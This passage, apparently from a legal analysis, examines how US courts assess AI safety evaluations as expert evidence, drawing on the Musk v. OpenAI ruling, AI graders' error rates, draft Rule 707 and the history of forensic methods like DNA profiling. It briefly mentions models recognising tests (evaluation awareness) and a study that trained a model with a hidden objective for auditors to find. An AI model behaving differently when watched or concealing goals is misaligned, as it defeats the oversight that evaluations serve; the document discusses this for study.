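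**Error rate.** The success rates were 30% with the model and 13% without it, a ratio of 2.25. The victims' expert calculated the ratio correctly, but 60 people are too few to support the conclusion. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.8 to 6.5, so the model might slightly reduce a novice's chance of success or multiply it by six.

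A result that isn't statistically significant also gives the developer's expert poor evidence that the model gives no help, because the study was too small to detect a difference reliably. If the true success rates were 30% and 13%, a study of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about a third of the time. The researchers would have needed about 90 people in each group to raise that to 80%.

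Testing more volunteers would reduce these errors but would not show how well success at the harmless procedure predicts success at the dangerous one. The dangerous procedure may be harder, or a determined criminal may work on it for months. Researchers can't run the dangerous procedure, so nobody knows the error rate of that prediction.

**Controlling standards.** Evaluators have no single protocol for such a study. The researchers can partly make up for this by writing their own before they start, stating how they will choose volunteers, how long each person gets and what counts as success. Two people who do not know which volunteers used the model can then mark the results independently. The protocol prevents the researchers from changing the rules after seeing the data. They could still choose an easy test, which an outside standard might prevent.

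**General acceptance.** Scientists have accepted randomised comparisons for decades, but they have no accepted way to convert the results into a probability that someone will make a weapon. The developer's lawyers will therefore describe the method as a randomised trial, while the victims' lawyers will describe it as predicting crime from a harmless exercise. Both descriptions are accurate, and the lawyers have even more reason to fight over them in a *Frye* state, where acceptance may decide whether the judge admits the evidence. A judge can avoid much of this argument by asking what the jury would use the expert's opinion for.

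Both experts would probably have to give narrower opinions than they wanted.

| Proposed opinion | Likely ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not help novices make dangerous substances | Exclude | The study could easily miss a large effect, and it used a harmless task |
| The model more than doubles a novice's chance of success | Exclude | The results are also compatible with no effect |
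| More volunteers succeeded with the model, but chance could explain the difference | Admit | The data and ordinary statistics support it |
| The study was too small to show that the model gives no help | Admit | The expert can demonstrate this by calculation |

The judge would still have to decide whether each narrow opinion helps the jury. The comparison of success rates is relevant to whether the model contributed to the poisoning, even though it cannot prove that the model did. If the victims had sued over something unrelated to laboratory skills, such as privacy, even a perfectly designed study would not help their case.

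It would be harder to make an alignment evaluation usable as evidence by narrowing what the witness claims. A witness could accurately report that an AI agent behaved well in a simulation, but the jury could infer little about its conduct elsewhere, because the agent may have recognized that it was being tested (evaluation awareness).

### The ruling on Stuart Russell

A federal judge applied these rules in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI. Musk claimed that OpenAI had breached its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. His lawyers offered Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly 50 years, as an expert on AI safety. OpenAI moved to exclude him under Rules 702 and 403. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted the motion only in part in *Pretrial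 Order No. 2* (25 March 2026).

The judge allowed Russell to give three of his four opinions: that AI is a powerful and transformative technology, that it presents substantial risks without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling it, and that companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks. She excluded the fourth, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody addressed them adequately.

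OpenAI argued that Russell's opinion on incentives rested on his "say-so" and an anonymous news article. The judge rejected this objection because of his experience in the field, including his work on AI safety policy, and noted that he had also cited evidence of massive private investment. She cited an earlier case in which an appeals court accepted 40 years in an industry as a sufficient basis for testimony. She gave experience fairly generous weight, but a long-standing observer of the field could reasonably make this claim without an experiment.

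The opinion on catastrophe included estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction. According to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer told the judge at a hearing that Russell had no scientific basis for putting the risk at 1% to 3% a year over ten years. At a constant rate, the risk over the decade would be about 10% to 26%. Musk's lawyers replied that they were citing industry leaders' estimates only to support Russell's view that a risk existed, and confirmed that he did not adopt the figures.

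That concession counted against them. The judge wrote that an expert cannot simply pass on other people's statements, and that where the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value. She objected to figures that the witness had neither calculated nor checked. She did not find that catastrophe was impossible, or that no expert could estimate its probability.

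Her treatment of Musk's financial expert, C. Paul Wazzan, supports this reading. Wazzan estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value, also a contestable figure. The judge said the issue was whether his method was unreliable or lacked sufficient facts, not whether she agreed with him, and found that he had adequately explained the estimate. An AI evaluator who gives a probability should therefore be able to show where each part of it came from. Citing a survey of famous researchers would not be enough if the evaluator could not defend the researchers' answers.

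The ruling leaves the hardest questions about AI evaluation open. Russell offered no opinion on OpenAI's specific safety practices, and the judge did not have to decide whether a test of any particular model was reliable. She did not go through the *Daubert* factors for his testimony. In summarizing Rule 702, she mentioned qualifications, relevance, reliability and judges' "broad discretion", but not the wording added in 2023 about what the party offering the expert must show. Other judges do not have to follow her, and a lawyer who cites the order as proof that courts accept AI safety science would be overstating the ruling.

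Another part of the order may matter more to developers who rely on outside testers. OpenAI had hired a law firm to investigate Altman's brief dismissal as chief executive in 2023. The judge let witnesses say that the company had consulted lawyers, but barred them from telling the jury that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation that OpenAI relied on. She wrote that allowing this testimony would require a "mini-trial" on the investigation. A judge who took the same view of safety testing might not let a developer's executive testify that an independent evaluator had cleared a model. The developer would have to call the evaluator as a witness, where the other side could question them.

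### When an AI model marks the answers

Many AI evaluations produce more answers than people can read, so testers have a language model mark them. The self-harm scores in the Raine case came from an AI grader. Lawyers have begun to challenge the practice. In August 2026, a group of authors asked a federal judge in California not to exclude their expert, who had used a language model in tests of whether an AI model memorises authors' styles and works. *Authors* (Mealey's, 2026) reports their argument that the expert easily passed the "low bar" for admissibility and that using a language model for testing was no reason to exclude the opinion. The judge had not yet ruled, and no decision appears to have been reported since.

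The paper makes a good argument against a blanket ban. Experts have long used instruments and software that they did not build, and human markers make mistakes too. Its description of the bar as low is harder to reconcile with the 2023 amendment. An expert who relies on an AI grader should at least be able to show how often the grader is wrong on the kind of material at issue.

A single figure for agreement with human markers does not settle whether an AI evaluation can be used as evidence. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are unsafe. An automated grader catches 18 of the unsafe answers but also flags 49 of the 980 safe ones. It marks 949 answers correctly, so its developer can advertise about 95% accuracy. But it reports 67 unsafe answers instead of 20, and nearly three-quarters of the answers it flags are safe. A plaintiff who relied on its results would claim a failure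 rate more than three times the true one. A more lenient grader could have the same overall accuracy but miss most of the unsafe answers, which would help the defendant.

The expert can fix this problem without waiting for the field to agree. People who do not know the grader's verdicts can mark a random sample of the answers it passed and another of those it flagged. The expert can then estimate how often the grader wrongly passes or flags answers, and correct the total. The opposing side should receive the grader's exact version and instructions, since a change to either may alter the marks. It should also ask whether the same company made the grader and the model under test, because related models may miss the same problems.

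People can agree fairly easily on whether a chatbot copied a paragraph, but they may disagree about whether it imitated an author's style or gave a distressed user too much encouragement. If the human markers disagree, there is no firm answer to compare the grader with. The expert should then report the disagreement, because a precise score would hide it.

Even if the judge admits the testimony, jurors may hold the use of AI against the witness. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert used ChatGPT to help create his report. Having a chatbot help with a report is different from using a tested grader, but an expert who can't explain the difference clearly may still fail to persuade the jury.

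### The stalled rule on AI-generated evidence

Rule 702 covers an AI grader when an expert relies on it. It does not clearly apply when a party offers the grader's output without an expert, for example through an employee who ran the software but does not know how it works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the draft, machine output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements.

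The committee that supervises changes to all federal court rules voted in June 2025 to publish the draft for comment. The Justice Department cast the only vote against publication, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

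Many critics objected to the phrase "machine-generated evidence". The Washington Legal Foundation pointed out that, taken literally, it would cover any computer printout (WLF, 2026). The published draft exempted simple scientific instruments, but critics found that phrase vague too. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, also considered the rule too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

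The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2026) raised a different concern, arguing that the draft assumed parties could present this evidence without an expert and might encourage them to do so. If a party presents only a printout, the defendant's lawyer has no expert to cross-examine about the system's mistakes. At a hearing in January 2026, a critic of the draft urged the committee to write standards for machines directly, because Rule 702 was worded for human witnesses (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

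Lawyers also disagreed about whether the problem existed yet. The Justice Department called it "anticipatory" and said it would rather have no Rule 707. A federal public defender replied that such evidence was already appearing in cases. She said that copying a phone's contents may need no expert, but using an AI tool to infer relationships from them is analysis that an expert would normally do.

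In May 2026 the Advisory Committee decided not to advance the rule. Its members preferred a revised draft that refers to "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires advance notice to the other side. Under this draft, the party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate. The committee chose to consult technology experts and lawyers before seeking more public comment, and in June the supervising committee left the draft for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version was now more than three years from taking effect.

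The next step was a meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the meeting was meant to evaluate whether the rule was necessary and, if so, how to make it workable. The meeting does not seem to have saved the project. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" it, amid concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define AI. The supervising committee, which would have to approve a new round of public comment, does not meet again until 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*.

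Rule 702, rather than Rule 707, will govern most disputes over safety evaluations because the parties will call experts. But the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules attached a note to its revised draft of Rule 707 with questions that a judge could ask today about an AI grader or an automated evaluation. Has anyone validated the system in circumstances similar to the case? Can someone reproduce or audit the output? Have people independent of the developer evaluated the system, and can the opposing side access it? The note has no legal force, but a judge can ask these questions without knowing which method evaluators will eventually prefer.

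Courts can admit some test results for reasons that have little to do with whether the test was reliable. Suppose a company's chatbot scores poorly on the company's own test a month before release, and managers read the result. A plaintiff may offer the score to show that the company had a warning, even if experts doubt that the test measured the danger accurately. The judge can tell jurors to consider the score only for that purpose. The rule against hearsay restricts the use of statements made outside court, but a plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements against it. The company needs an exception to the rule to use its own report as proof that the model was safe.

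### Who benefits from strict gatekeeping

Excluding unreliable evidence from both sides can still favor one of them, depending on who has the burden of proof at trial. In the poisoning case, the judge would probably stop both experts from giving their broad opinions. The victims would be left with a study that cannot show whether the model helped. Unless they had other evidence, such as the poisoner's conversations with the chatbot, the developer could win judgment without a trial, as the manufacturer of Bendectin did.

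Critics of strict gatekeeping can add that the developer decided how many volunteers to test, and that a smaller study would have been even less informative. The developer has less reason to pay for a study that might give a clear answer if inconclusive evidence protects it. It also controls the model, the records and often the permission to test. The victims' expert may have no error rate to offer because the developer never measured one or let anyone else do so. These critics would rather let jurors hear both experts and decide whom to believe. They can cite *Daubert* itself, in which the Supreme Court described cross-examination, opposing evidence and careful instructions as the usual ways to attack "shaky but admissible" evidence.

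The best reply is that these safeguards depend on information about how reliable a method is. A good lawyer can show jurors that an expert miscounted or earned a large fee. But if nobody knows how often a method gives the wrong answer, the lawyer can show that the error rate is unknown but can't tell jurors how much to discount the result. Jurors may then give the most weight to the witness with the more precise number or the better manner. In the Raine case, for example, they might mistake GPT-4o's score of 73.5% for the share of real conversations that go well. Gatekeeping also protects people with less power than a technology company. In a criminal case the prosecution has the burden of proof, and strict rules may keep a jury from convicting someone on the output of a system that nobody has validated.

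The reply justifies excluding the broad opinions in the poisoning case, but not the whole study. Jurors can understand that nine people succeeded with the model and four without it, and that the groups were small. Narrowing the testimony would not fully address the critics' concern, because the victims could still lose for lack of proof. That result follows from the burden of proof, and a judge should not admit an unsupported opinion to prevent it.

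The judge can reduce unequal access before ruling by ordering the developer to hand over the study's records and let the victims' expert test the same version of the model under supervision. If the developer deleted that version after it should have expected a lawsuit, federal rules let the judge take steps to undo the victims' disadvantage. If the developer deleted it to keep it out of the case, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the missing evidence would have hurt the developer.

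## How courts handled earlier young sciences

A judge who rules on an AI evaluation today cannot know how the method will look in 20 years, but the record of several older kinds of evidence is now fairly clear. Scientists fixed the main faults in DNA profiling within about eight years of its arrival in American courts, while errors in some other methods lasted for decades and sent innocent people to prison.

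| Evidence | Who first vouched for it | What exposed its faults | How long correction took |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA profiling | Testing companies and molecular biologists | Defence experts who examined the raw results | About eight years (1988–1996) |
| Bite marks | Dentists | DNA tests in old cases, then error studies | Over 40 years from a leading 1975 case, and lawyers still offer it |
| Signs of arson | Fire investigators | Experimental fires | Decades |
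| Bullet lead | The FBI laboratory | A retired FBI metallurgist, then an outside review | About 40 years (1960s–2005) |
| Fingerprints | Police examiners | A false match in a terrorism case, then error studies | A century until the first large error study (1911–2011) |
| Claims that breast implants cause immune disease | Doctors testifying for patients | Studies of large groups of women | About 14 years (1984–1998) |

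### DNA profiling before anyone objected

In the late 1980s, laboratories made DNA profiles by cutting DNA at particular sequences, sorting the fragments by length in a gel, and marking some of them so that they appeared as bands on X-ray film. If the bands from a bloodstain lined up with a person's, the laboratory declared a match. Biologists had used these techniques in research and medicine for years, so the companies selling the tests were relying on respectable science. Kaye (2025), in *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence*, describes a first phase in which the opposing side rarely called an expert and courts readily admitted the results. One New York judge called DNA testing "the single greatest advance in the 'search for truth'" since cross-examination.

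Defendants had practical reasons for not objecting. Few lawyers understood how the tests could fail, and some defendants could not afford to find out, according to Banbury Center's *DNA Technology and Forensic Science* (2017), a history of a 1988 conference. The companies also claimed that a test gave either the right result or no result, and Thompson (2012), in *Forensic DNA Evidence*, notes that appeals courts often repeated such claims. Yet crime laboratory directors in California had already sent test samples to three companies. The National Research Council's *DNA Technology in Forensic Science* (1992) reports that one company declared a false match among 50 samples in each of the first two rounds, because it loaded a sample wrongly in one round and mixed DNA samples in the other. A second company made one error in the first round.

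### The watch in *People v. Castro*

In February 1987, Vilma Ponce, who was seven months pregnant, and her two-year-old daughter were stabbed to death in New York. Police arrested Joseph Castro and found what looked like blood on his watch. Castro said the blood was his own. The DNA testing company Lifecodes reported that it matched Ponce's, and its scientists put the odds against a coincidence at 100 million to one, according to The Scientist's *DNA Forensic Testing Industry Faces Challenge to Credibility*.

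The hearing on whether to admit this evidence lasted 12 weeks and produced about 5,000 pages of transcript. The defence lawyers, Barry Scheck and Peter Neufeld, had recruited geneticists who went through the films band by band. At one location, Ponce's sample had three bands and the sample from the watch had five. If the two extra bands came from human DNA, the blood was not Ponce's. Lifecodes attributed them to bacteria, but its test for bacterial DNA showed nothing in those positions. Lifecodes could have repeated the original test or exposed the film for longer, but it did neither before the hearing, and by then it was too late.

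Scheck and Neufeld had discussed the evidence with scientists from both sides at the 1988 conference, which Lifecodes had helped pay for. The expert witnesses later met outside the courtroom and wrote a joint statement. According to the Banbury Center history, they told the court that serious flaws in the analysis invalidated the reported match. Two of the prosecution's experts, Richard Roberts and Carl Dobkin, returned to the stand for the defence and testified that the crucial test was inconclusive.

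In *People v. Castro* (1989), Judge Gerald Sheindlin noted that every earlier ruling he could find favoured DNA evidence. Instead of following them, he asked whether scientists accepted the theory, whether they accepted the techniques, and whether this laboratory had carried out those techniques properly. He answered yes to the first two and no to the third, and excluded the match with Ponce. He still admitted the same tests as evidence that the blood was not Castro's, because the bands were plainly in different places and no expert disputed that finding.

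His answer to the second question was less convincing. Two defence experts had testified that DNA identification would be reliable in about six months. Sheindlin reasoned that since they had not named any technique that still needed inventing, DNA identification must already be reliable. But a field can have all the techniques it needs and still lack laboratories that use them consistently. Similarly, AI evaluators know how to calculate margins of error but often leave them out.

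Castro pleaded guilty, so no jury heard the case. The legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin, quoted in University of Washington teaching slides, points out that the ruling changed no legal rule. Its main effect was on scientists, who began developing more reliable procedures. The judge also listed what a party offering DNA evidence should give the other side, including copies of the films and laboratory notebooks, a chance to examine the original films, the rule for declaring a match and a statement of any known errors. A court could ask an AI evaluator for close equivalents: the full transcripts, the scoring rule and a record of runs that went wrong.

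### How rare is a matching profile?

Even a correctly declared match means little without an estimate of how many other people would match too. At each location in the DNA, or *locus*, a person inherits one version, or *allele*, from each parent. If two alleles make up fractions *p* and *q* of all those at a locus in the population, the share of people who carry both is 2*pq*, because either parent could have supplied either one. Laboratories calculated this share for each locus and multiplied the results, a method known as the *product rule*.

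If a DNA profile covers four loci and every allele has a frequency of 3%, the share of people with the matching pair of alleles at each locus is 2 × 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.0018. Multiplying the four shares gives 0.0018<sup>4</sup>, about 1 in 95 billion. No laboratory could check such a figure by counting, since its database might hold only a few hundred people.

The multiplication is valid only if the alleles are independent. The National Research Council gave the example that if one European in ten has blond hair, one in ten has blue eyes and one in ten has fair skin, more than one in 1,000 will probably have all three, because the traits tend to occur together. Some geneticists feared that ethnic subgroups would cause the same problem with DNA. Others thought the effect was too small to matter. Their evidence was that among 7.6 million comparisons between pairs of profiles in the FBI's database,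 none matched at all five loci and only one matched at three. In one Manhattan murder investigation, estimates of how common a profile was ranged from 1 in 500 to 1 in 739 billion, depending on the method of calculation.

As a compromise, the Council's 1992 committee recommended that researchers sample 15 to 20 distinct populations and that laboratories use an interim "ceiling" rule in the meantime. For each allele, a laboratory would make a cautious upper estimate of its frequency in each of several racial groups, then use the highest estimate or 10%, whichever was larger. If 10% is the larger figure for every allele in the example, the share at each locus becomes 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.02, and the profile's frequency becomes 0.02<sup>4</sup>, about 1 in 6 million. At that rate, roughly 40 people in the United States would have shared the profile in 1992, compared with probably nobody else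 at a rate of 1 in 95 billion.

The rule was meant to let courts use DNA evidence while research continued, but it also gave defendants a new argument. As Kaye explains, by proposing a different calculation, the committee seemed to undermine the claim that scientists accepted the usual one. Several state supreme courts decided during this period that general acceptance was lacking. A cautious recommendation from a scientific body can therefore count as evidence of disagreement in a *Frye* state, even if the body's members support the underlying method.

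Critics called the rule arbitrary, with some justification, because nobody had measured a frequency of 10% for most of the alleles it applied to. Eric Lander, who had testified for Castro and later served on the 1992 committee, tried to clear up the confusion in 1994 with Bruce Budowle of the FBI. They wrote that the committee had never meant to stop experts from also giving their own best estimates, and that it had not made this clear in its report.

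New data did more to settle the argument. Researchers had studied many more populations by 1996, when a second National Research Council committee concluded in *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* that the product rule was generally sound. The committee recommended corrections for subgroups. In the example, assuming that members of a subgroup are about 1% more alike than the wider population changes the estimate from 1 in 95 billion to about 1 in 11 billion. Even at 3%, it is about 1 in 600 million. The 10% floor had allowed for far more variation than researchers found. Courts almost always returned to accepting the usual method.

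The dispute distracted attention from the larger risk of laboratory error. If a laboratory declares a false match once in every 500 tests, it hardly matters whether the chance of a coincidental match is one in 6 million or one in 95 billion. The 1992 committee recommended telling jurors the laboratory's error rate alongside the chance of a coincidence. An AI developer's report of a very small probability of harm raises the same question of how often its testers make mistakes.

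### Methods that lasted for decades

Bite-mark comparison entered American courts with much less science behind it. In *People v. Marx* (1975), three dentists told a California court that a defendant's teeth had made a wound on a murdered woman's nose. The appeals court acknowledged that there was no established science of identifying people this way. It allowed the testimony because the bite was unusually clear and jurors could look at the models and photographs themselves. Later courts cited *Marx* when they admitted evidence from much poorer bite marks.

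An Arizona jury convicted Ray Krone of murder in 1992, largely because a dentist said Krone's teeth matched a bite on the victim. DNA cleared Krone ten years later and implicated another man. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology found in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) that examiners in the few available studies typically made false matches more than 10% of the time and could not consistently agree on whether an injury was a human bite. Some practitioners warned that excluding bite-mark evidence would make it harder to convict guilty people. The council replied that the answer was to develop a valid method, though it thought bite-mark analysis had little chance of becoming one.

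Fire investigators relied on rules taught by older colleagues. They believed that certain burn patterns on a floor showed where an arsonist had poured petrol, and that finely cracked glass meant an unnaturally hot fire. In 1991 investigators in Jacksonville, Florida, were preparing to prosecute a man over a house fire that had killed six people. To test his account, they set fire to a similar house nearby without using petrol. Within five minutes a whole room burst into flames, and the fire left floor marks like those they had blamed on petrol. Prosecutors dropped the charges.

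In 1992, a national guide for fire investigators rejected many of the signs that had been used to identify arson. That year a Texas jury convicted Cameron Todd Willingham of murdering his three daughters by arson, after investigators relied on several of those signs in their testimony. Texas executed Willingham in 2004, although a fire scientist had sent the state a report disputing the evidence. A better method had existed for 12 years by then, but the courts had no routine way to apply it to old convictions.

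Bullet-lead comparison failed for a different reason. The FBI accurately measured traces of elements such as antimony and copper in a bullet from a crime scene and in a suspect's ammunition, but its experts sometimes told jurors, with little evidence, that matching bullets probably came from the same box. William Tobin, a retired FBI metallurgist, began to check that assumption against how manufacturers make bullets. In 2004 a National Research Council committee found that a single batch of lead could produce anywhere from 12,000 to 35 million small bullets. The FBI stopped using the technique the next year.

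Bullet lead analysis is the closest of these failures to AI evaluation. The chemists' measurements were repeatable and precise, and a judge who examined only the laboratory work would have found little wrong. The error was in the inference drawn from those measurements, and a developer makes the same kind of error by treating a benchmark score as proof of safety.

### The 2009 and 2016 reviews

DNA testing let researchers find out who had really left a hair or a bloodstain, which traditional forensic methods could not do. In 2002, FBI scientists retested hairs from old cases and found that 9 of 80 pairs that examiners had called indistinguishable under the microscope came from different people. A later review of trial transcripts found that FBI hair examiners had made scientifically invalid statements in more than 95% of the cases where prosecutors used their testimony against a defendant.

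*Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (National Research Council, 2009) concluded that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person consistently and with high certainty. The *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (National Academies and Federal Judicial Center, 2025) describes the reaction. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences supported the recommendations, but a prosecutor told a Senate committee that the report was an "agenda-driven attack". Senator Jeff Sessions objected to casting doubt on principles "that we've been using for decades". As attorney general in 2017, Sessions let the charter of a national commission on forensic science expire.

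The president's advisers, PCAST, went further in 2016 and said that a method needs two kinds of validity. *Foundational validity* means that studies have measured the method's accuracy and found it good enough for its purpose. *Validity as applied* means that the examiner used the method properly in the case at hand. For methods that rely on human judgement, PCAST required studies in which many examiners judge samples whose true source the researchers already know. Neither long experience nor agreement among practitioners could replace those studies.

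Fingerprint examiners had by then done some of this work, a century after the Illinois Supreme Court approved their evidence in *People v. Jennings* (1911). They had often claimed to be infallible, but in 2004 the FBI wrongly linked a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. In a large FBI study, examiners falsely matched prints from different people about once in 604 comparisons, and the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306. In another crime laboratory's study, the rate was about 1 in 24 and could be as high as 1 in 18. PCAST noted that problems with individual studies might explain part of this difference. It accepted fingerprint comparison as valid, but warned that the error rate was probably higher than many jurors would expect.

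These figures depend on how researchers treat cases in which the examiner declines to decide. Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs of prints from different people. They declare 8 false matches, correctly rule out 392 pairs and call the other 600 inconclusive. The error rate is 0.8% of all comparisons but 2% of those in which they reached a conclusion. The advisers preferred the second figure. Examiners could lower the first by calling hard cases inconclusive, and jurors mostly hear from examiners who reached a conclusion. An AI grader that skips difficult answers raises the same issue.

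The advisers also wanted studies to be repeated before they would call a method valid. The one well-designed study of firearms examiners, who match bullets and cartridge cases to guns, found a false-match rate of about 1 in 66, but nobody had repeated it, so the advisers declined to call the method valid. The Justice Department and a national association of prosecutors objected that these criteria were too narrow. The prosecutors argued that some methods rest on experience rather than science and do not need validation studies. According to the National Academies and Federal Judicial Center, the advisers answered that none of their critics had proposed another way to show that such a method works.

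### When earlier rulings replace evidence

Courts kept admitting these methods even though little about them had been measured, partly because judges tend to follow earlier judges. In *United States v. Havvard* (2000), a federal judge in Indiana reasoned that fingerprint identification had been tested for about 100 years in trials with the highest possible stakes. But a trial is a poor test of a forensic method, because if an examiner wrongly declares a match and the jury believes it, the resulting conviction looks like another success.

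Courts have good reason to rely on precedent, since few could spend 12 weeks on the science in every burglary case and defendants in similar positions should get similar treatment. A ruling deserves to be followed if the earlier judge saw good evidence that the method worked. But in many of the early DNA cases nobody called an opposing expert, and in *Marx* the court relied on one exceptional wound. A lawyer who counts such decisions to show that "courts across the country accept" a method can make a single untested assumption look like a consensus.

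Courts can also accept a newer technique because it shares a name with an established one. DNA analysis works very well on a sample from one person. When several people have touched the same object, their profiles overlap, and the examiner may not know how many people there were. PCAST found that examiners' judgement was not a reliable way to interpret such mixtures. Studies supported some computer programs, but only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. A judge who noted only that courts accept DNA evidence would miss that limit. Similarly, an AI evaluation method that works for a chatbot that answers questions may not work for an agent that works alone for hours.

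Courts can reopen these questions. In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), a federal judge in Minnesota relied on a report from a special master, a court-appointed outside specialist, to decide whether one of these DNA programs was sound. A 2013 Texas law lets prisoners challenge a conviction when the science behind it has changed.

### Breast implants and the missing studies

In the criminal cases, courts trusted weak methods for too long. The breast-implant litigation began when studies were lacking. Women with silicone implants reported joint pain, fatigue and immune diseases, and some doctors blamed leaking silicone. In 1984 a San Francisco jury awarded one woman about $1.7 million. In 1991 another jury awarded $7.3 million to Mariann Hopkins, and an appeals court upheld the verdict although no large study of women with implants supported the claim.

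In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took most silicone breast implants off the market because the manufacturers had not shown them to be safe, as the rules for medical devices required. It did not say that the implants caused disease. Women who sued the manufacturers had to prove that the implants had made them ill, so the same lack of evidence should have counted against them in court. But many people took the FDA's decision as a sign of danger, and lawsuits multiplied. In 1994 manufacturers agreed to a settlement of more than $4 billion, which later collapsed because there were too many claims. Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

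The first substantial study appeared a few months after the settlement. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic compared 749 women who had implants with about twice as many who did not, and found almost identical rates of connective tissue disease. But the diseases are rare, so the results were compatible with a risk anywhere from a third of normal to nearly three times normal. A study of that size could not rule out a doubling of risk, the threshold in *Daubert*. Larger studies followed, and most found little or no increase.

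In 1996 Sam Pointer, the federal judge in charge of the combined lawsuits, appointed four scientists with no stake in the outcome, who specialized in immunology, epidemiology, toxicology and rheumatology. They spent about two years reviewing the research and hearing from both sides' experts, and reported in 1998 that the evidence did not show that implants caused these diseases. Lawyers could then question them on video, and the recordings could be used in trials around the country. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, reached much the same conclusion in 1999, although it found that ruptures and painful scarring were common.

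The panel worked well because by 1998 it had good studies to review. In 1991, four equally capable scientists could have said little beyond that the answer was unknown. The panel's conclusion also covered only the diseases it had examined. In 2011 the FDA reported a possible link between breast implants and a rare lymphoma, and later research confirmed it. A court that appoints a panel on AI evaluation should expect similar limits. The panel could assess whether a developer's tests support the developer's conclusions, but it could not make up for missing uplift studies.

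### Why some errors lasted longer

Many scientists understood DNA profiling and did not depend on it for a living. Lander could criticise Lifecodes without risking his career because he worked in medical genetics. In contrast, almost everybody who understood bite-mark comparison practised it, and the bullet-lead critic had to retire from the FBI before he took up the subject. Many AI evaluators work for developers or need their permission to test, so a court may have trouble finding people who know the subject and are free to be blunt. University researchers and government institutes are the most likely source of such experts.

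Knowing the right answer in advance also helped. A laboratory that mixes up two samples in a proficiency test finds out, because the organisers know whose blood was in each tube. Fire investigators had no such check until someone deliberately burned a house as a test. Their ordinary casework could not reveal their mistakes, because a guilty suspect's denial looked the same as an innocent suspect's.

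Money mattered less consistently. Castro's lawyers succeeded through persistence and the help of academics, but most defendants could not have paid for a 12-week hearing. The implant manufacturers could afford any expert, but they had sold the product for decades without doing the studies they needed to defend it. A rich opponent can expose a bad method quickly if the raw data exist. In the AI cases, the developer usually has both the money and the data, so the person with the strongest reason to look for mistakes may have neither.

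### Where AI evaluation differs

The history is a poor guide to AI in one important respect. Human DNA is the same in 2026 as it was in 1989, so laboratories could retest old samples, and each improvement in the method added to what scientists already knew. Developers, however, replace AI models within months. If researchers spent eight years validating a test on one model, that model would be obsolete long before they finished. An error rate measured on an old model may not apply to a new one that reasons differently or uses different tools.

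Blood also behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it, but an AI model may not. Forensic scientists face a similar problem with examiners, who may take more care when they know that a sample is a test. Laboratories can disguise test samples as ordinary casework. AI evaluators try to do the same with realistic simulations, but a model may still recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A developer can also change a model's results by training it, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the test, whereas a suspect's fingerprints don't change when the police publish their method.

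AI evaluators have an advantage over earlier forensic scientists because they can run a model thousands of times, as long as someone has kept a copy. A bloodstain may be large enough for only one test, and Sheindlin observed that a failed experiment could not be repeated.

AI researchers can also create cases with a known answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, without seeing its training data. Like a proficiency test, this exercise measures the testers rather than the model, so the results may remain useful when the model changes. Four teams are too few to give an error rate, and a goal planted deliberately may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

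A judge who admits an AI evaluation can make the ruling harder to misuse by stating the model version and kind of task it covers, the evidence of accuracy, and whether the other side had an expert. If a lawyer cites the ruling years later for a different model, the next judge can see how little of that evidence still applies.

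## Backing up an advertised claim about AI safety

An advertiser needs its evidence before it publishes a claim, whereas a judge considers an AI evaluation after someone has sued. Suppose a company is launching a chatbot for the general public and wants the launch page to say "our testing shows this model is safe". The company's lawyer has to approve the sentence, and an FTC official may later ask for the evidence behind it. Both should follow the three steps that Judge Srinivasan described in *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), an appeals court ruling on health claims for pomegranate juice. The steps are to determine what the advertisement claims, whether those claims are false, misleading or unsubstantiated, and whether they matter to customers.

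### What the sentence claims

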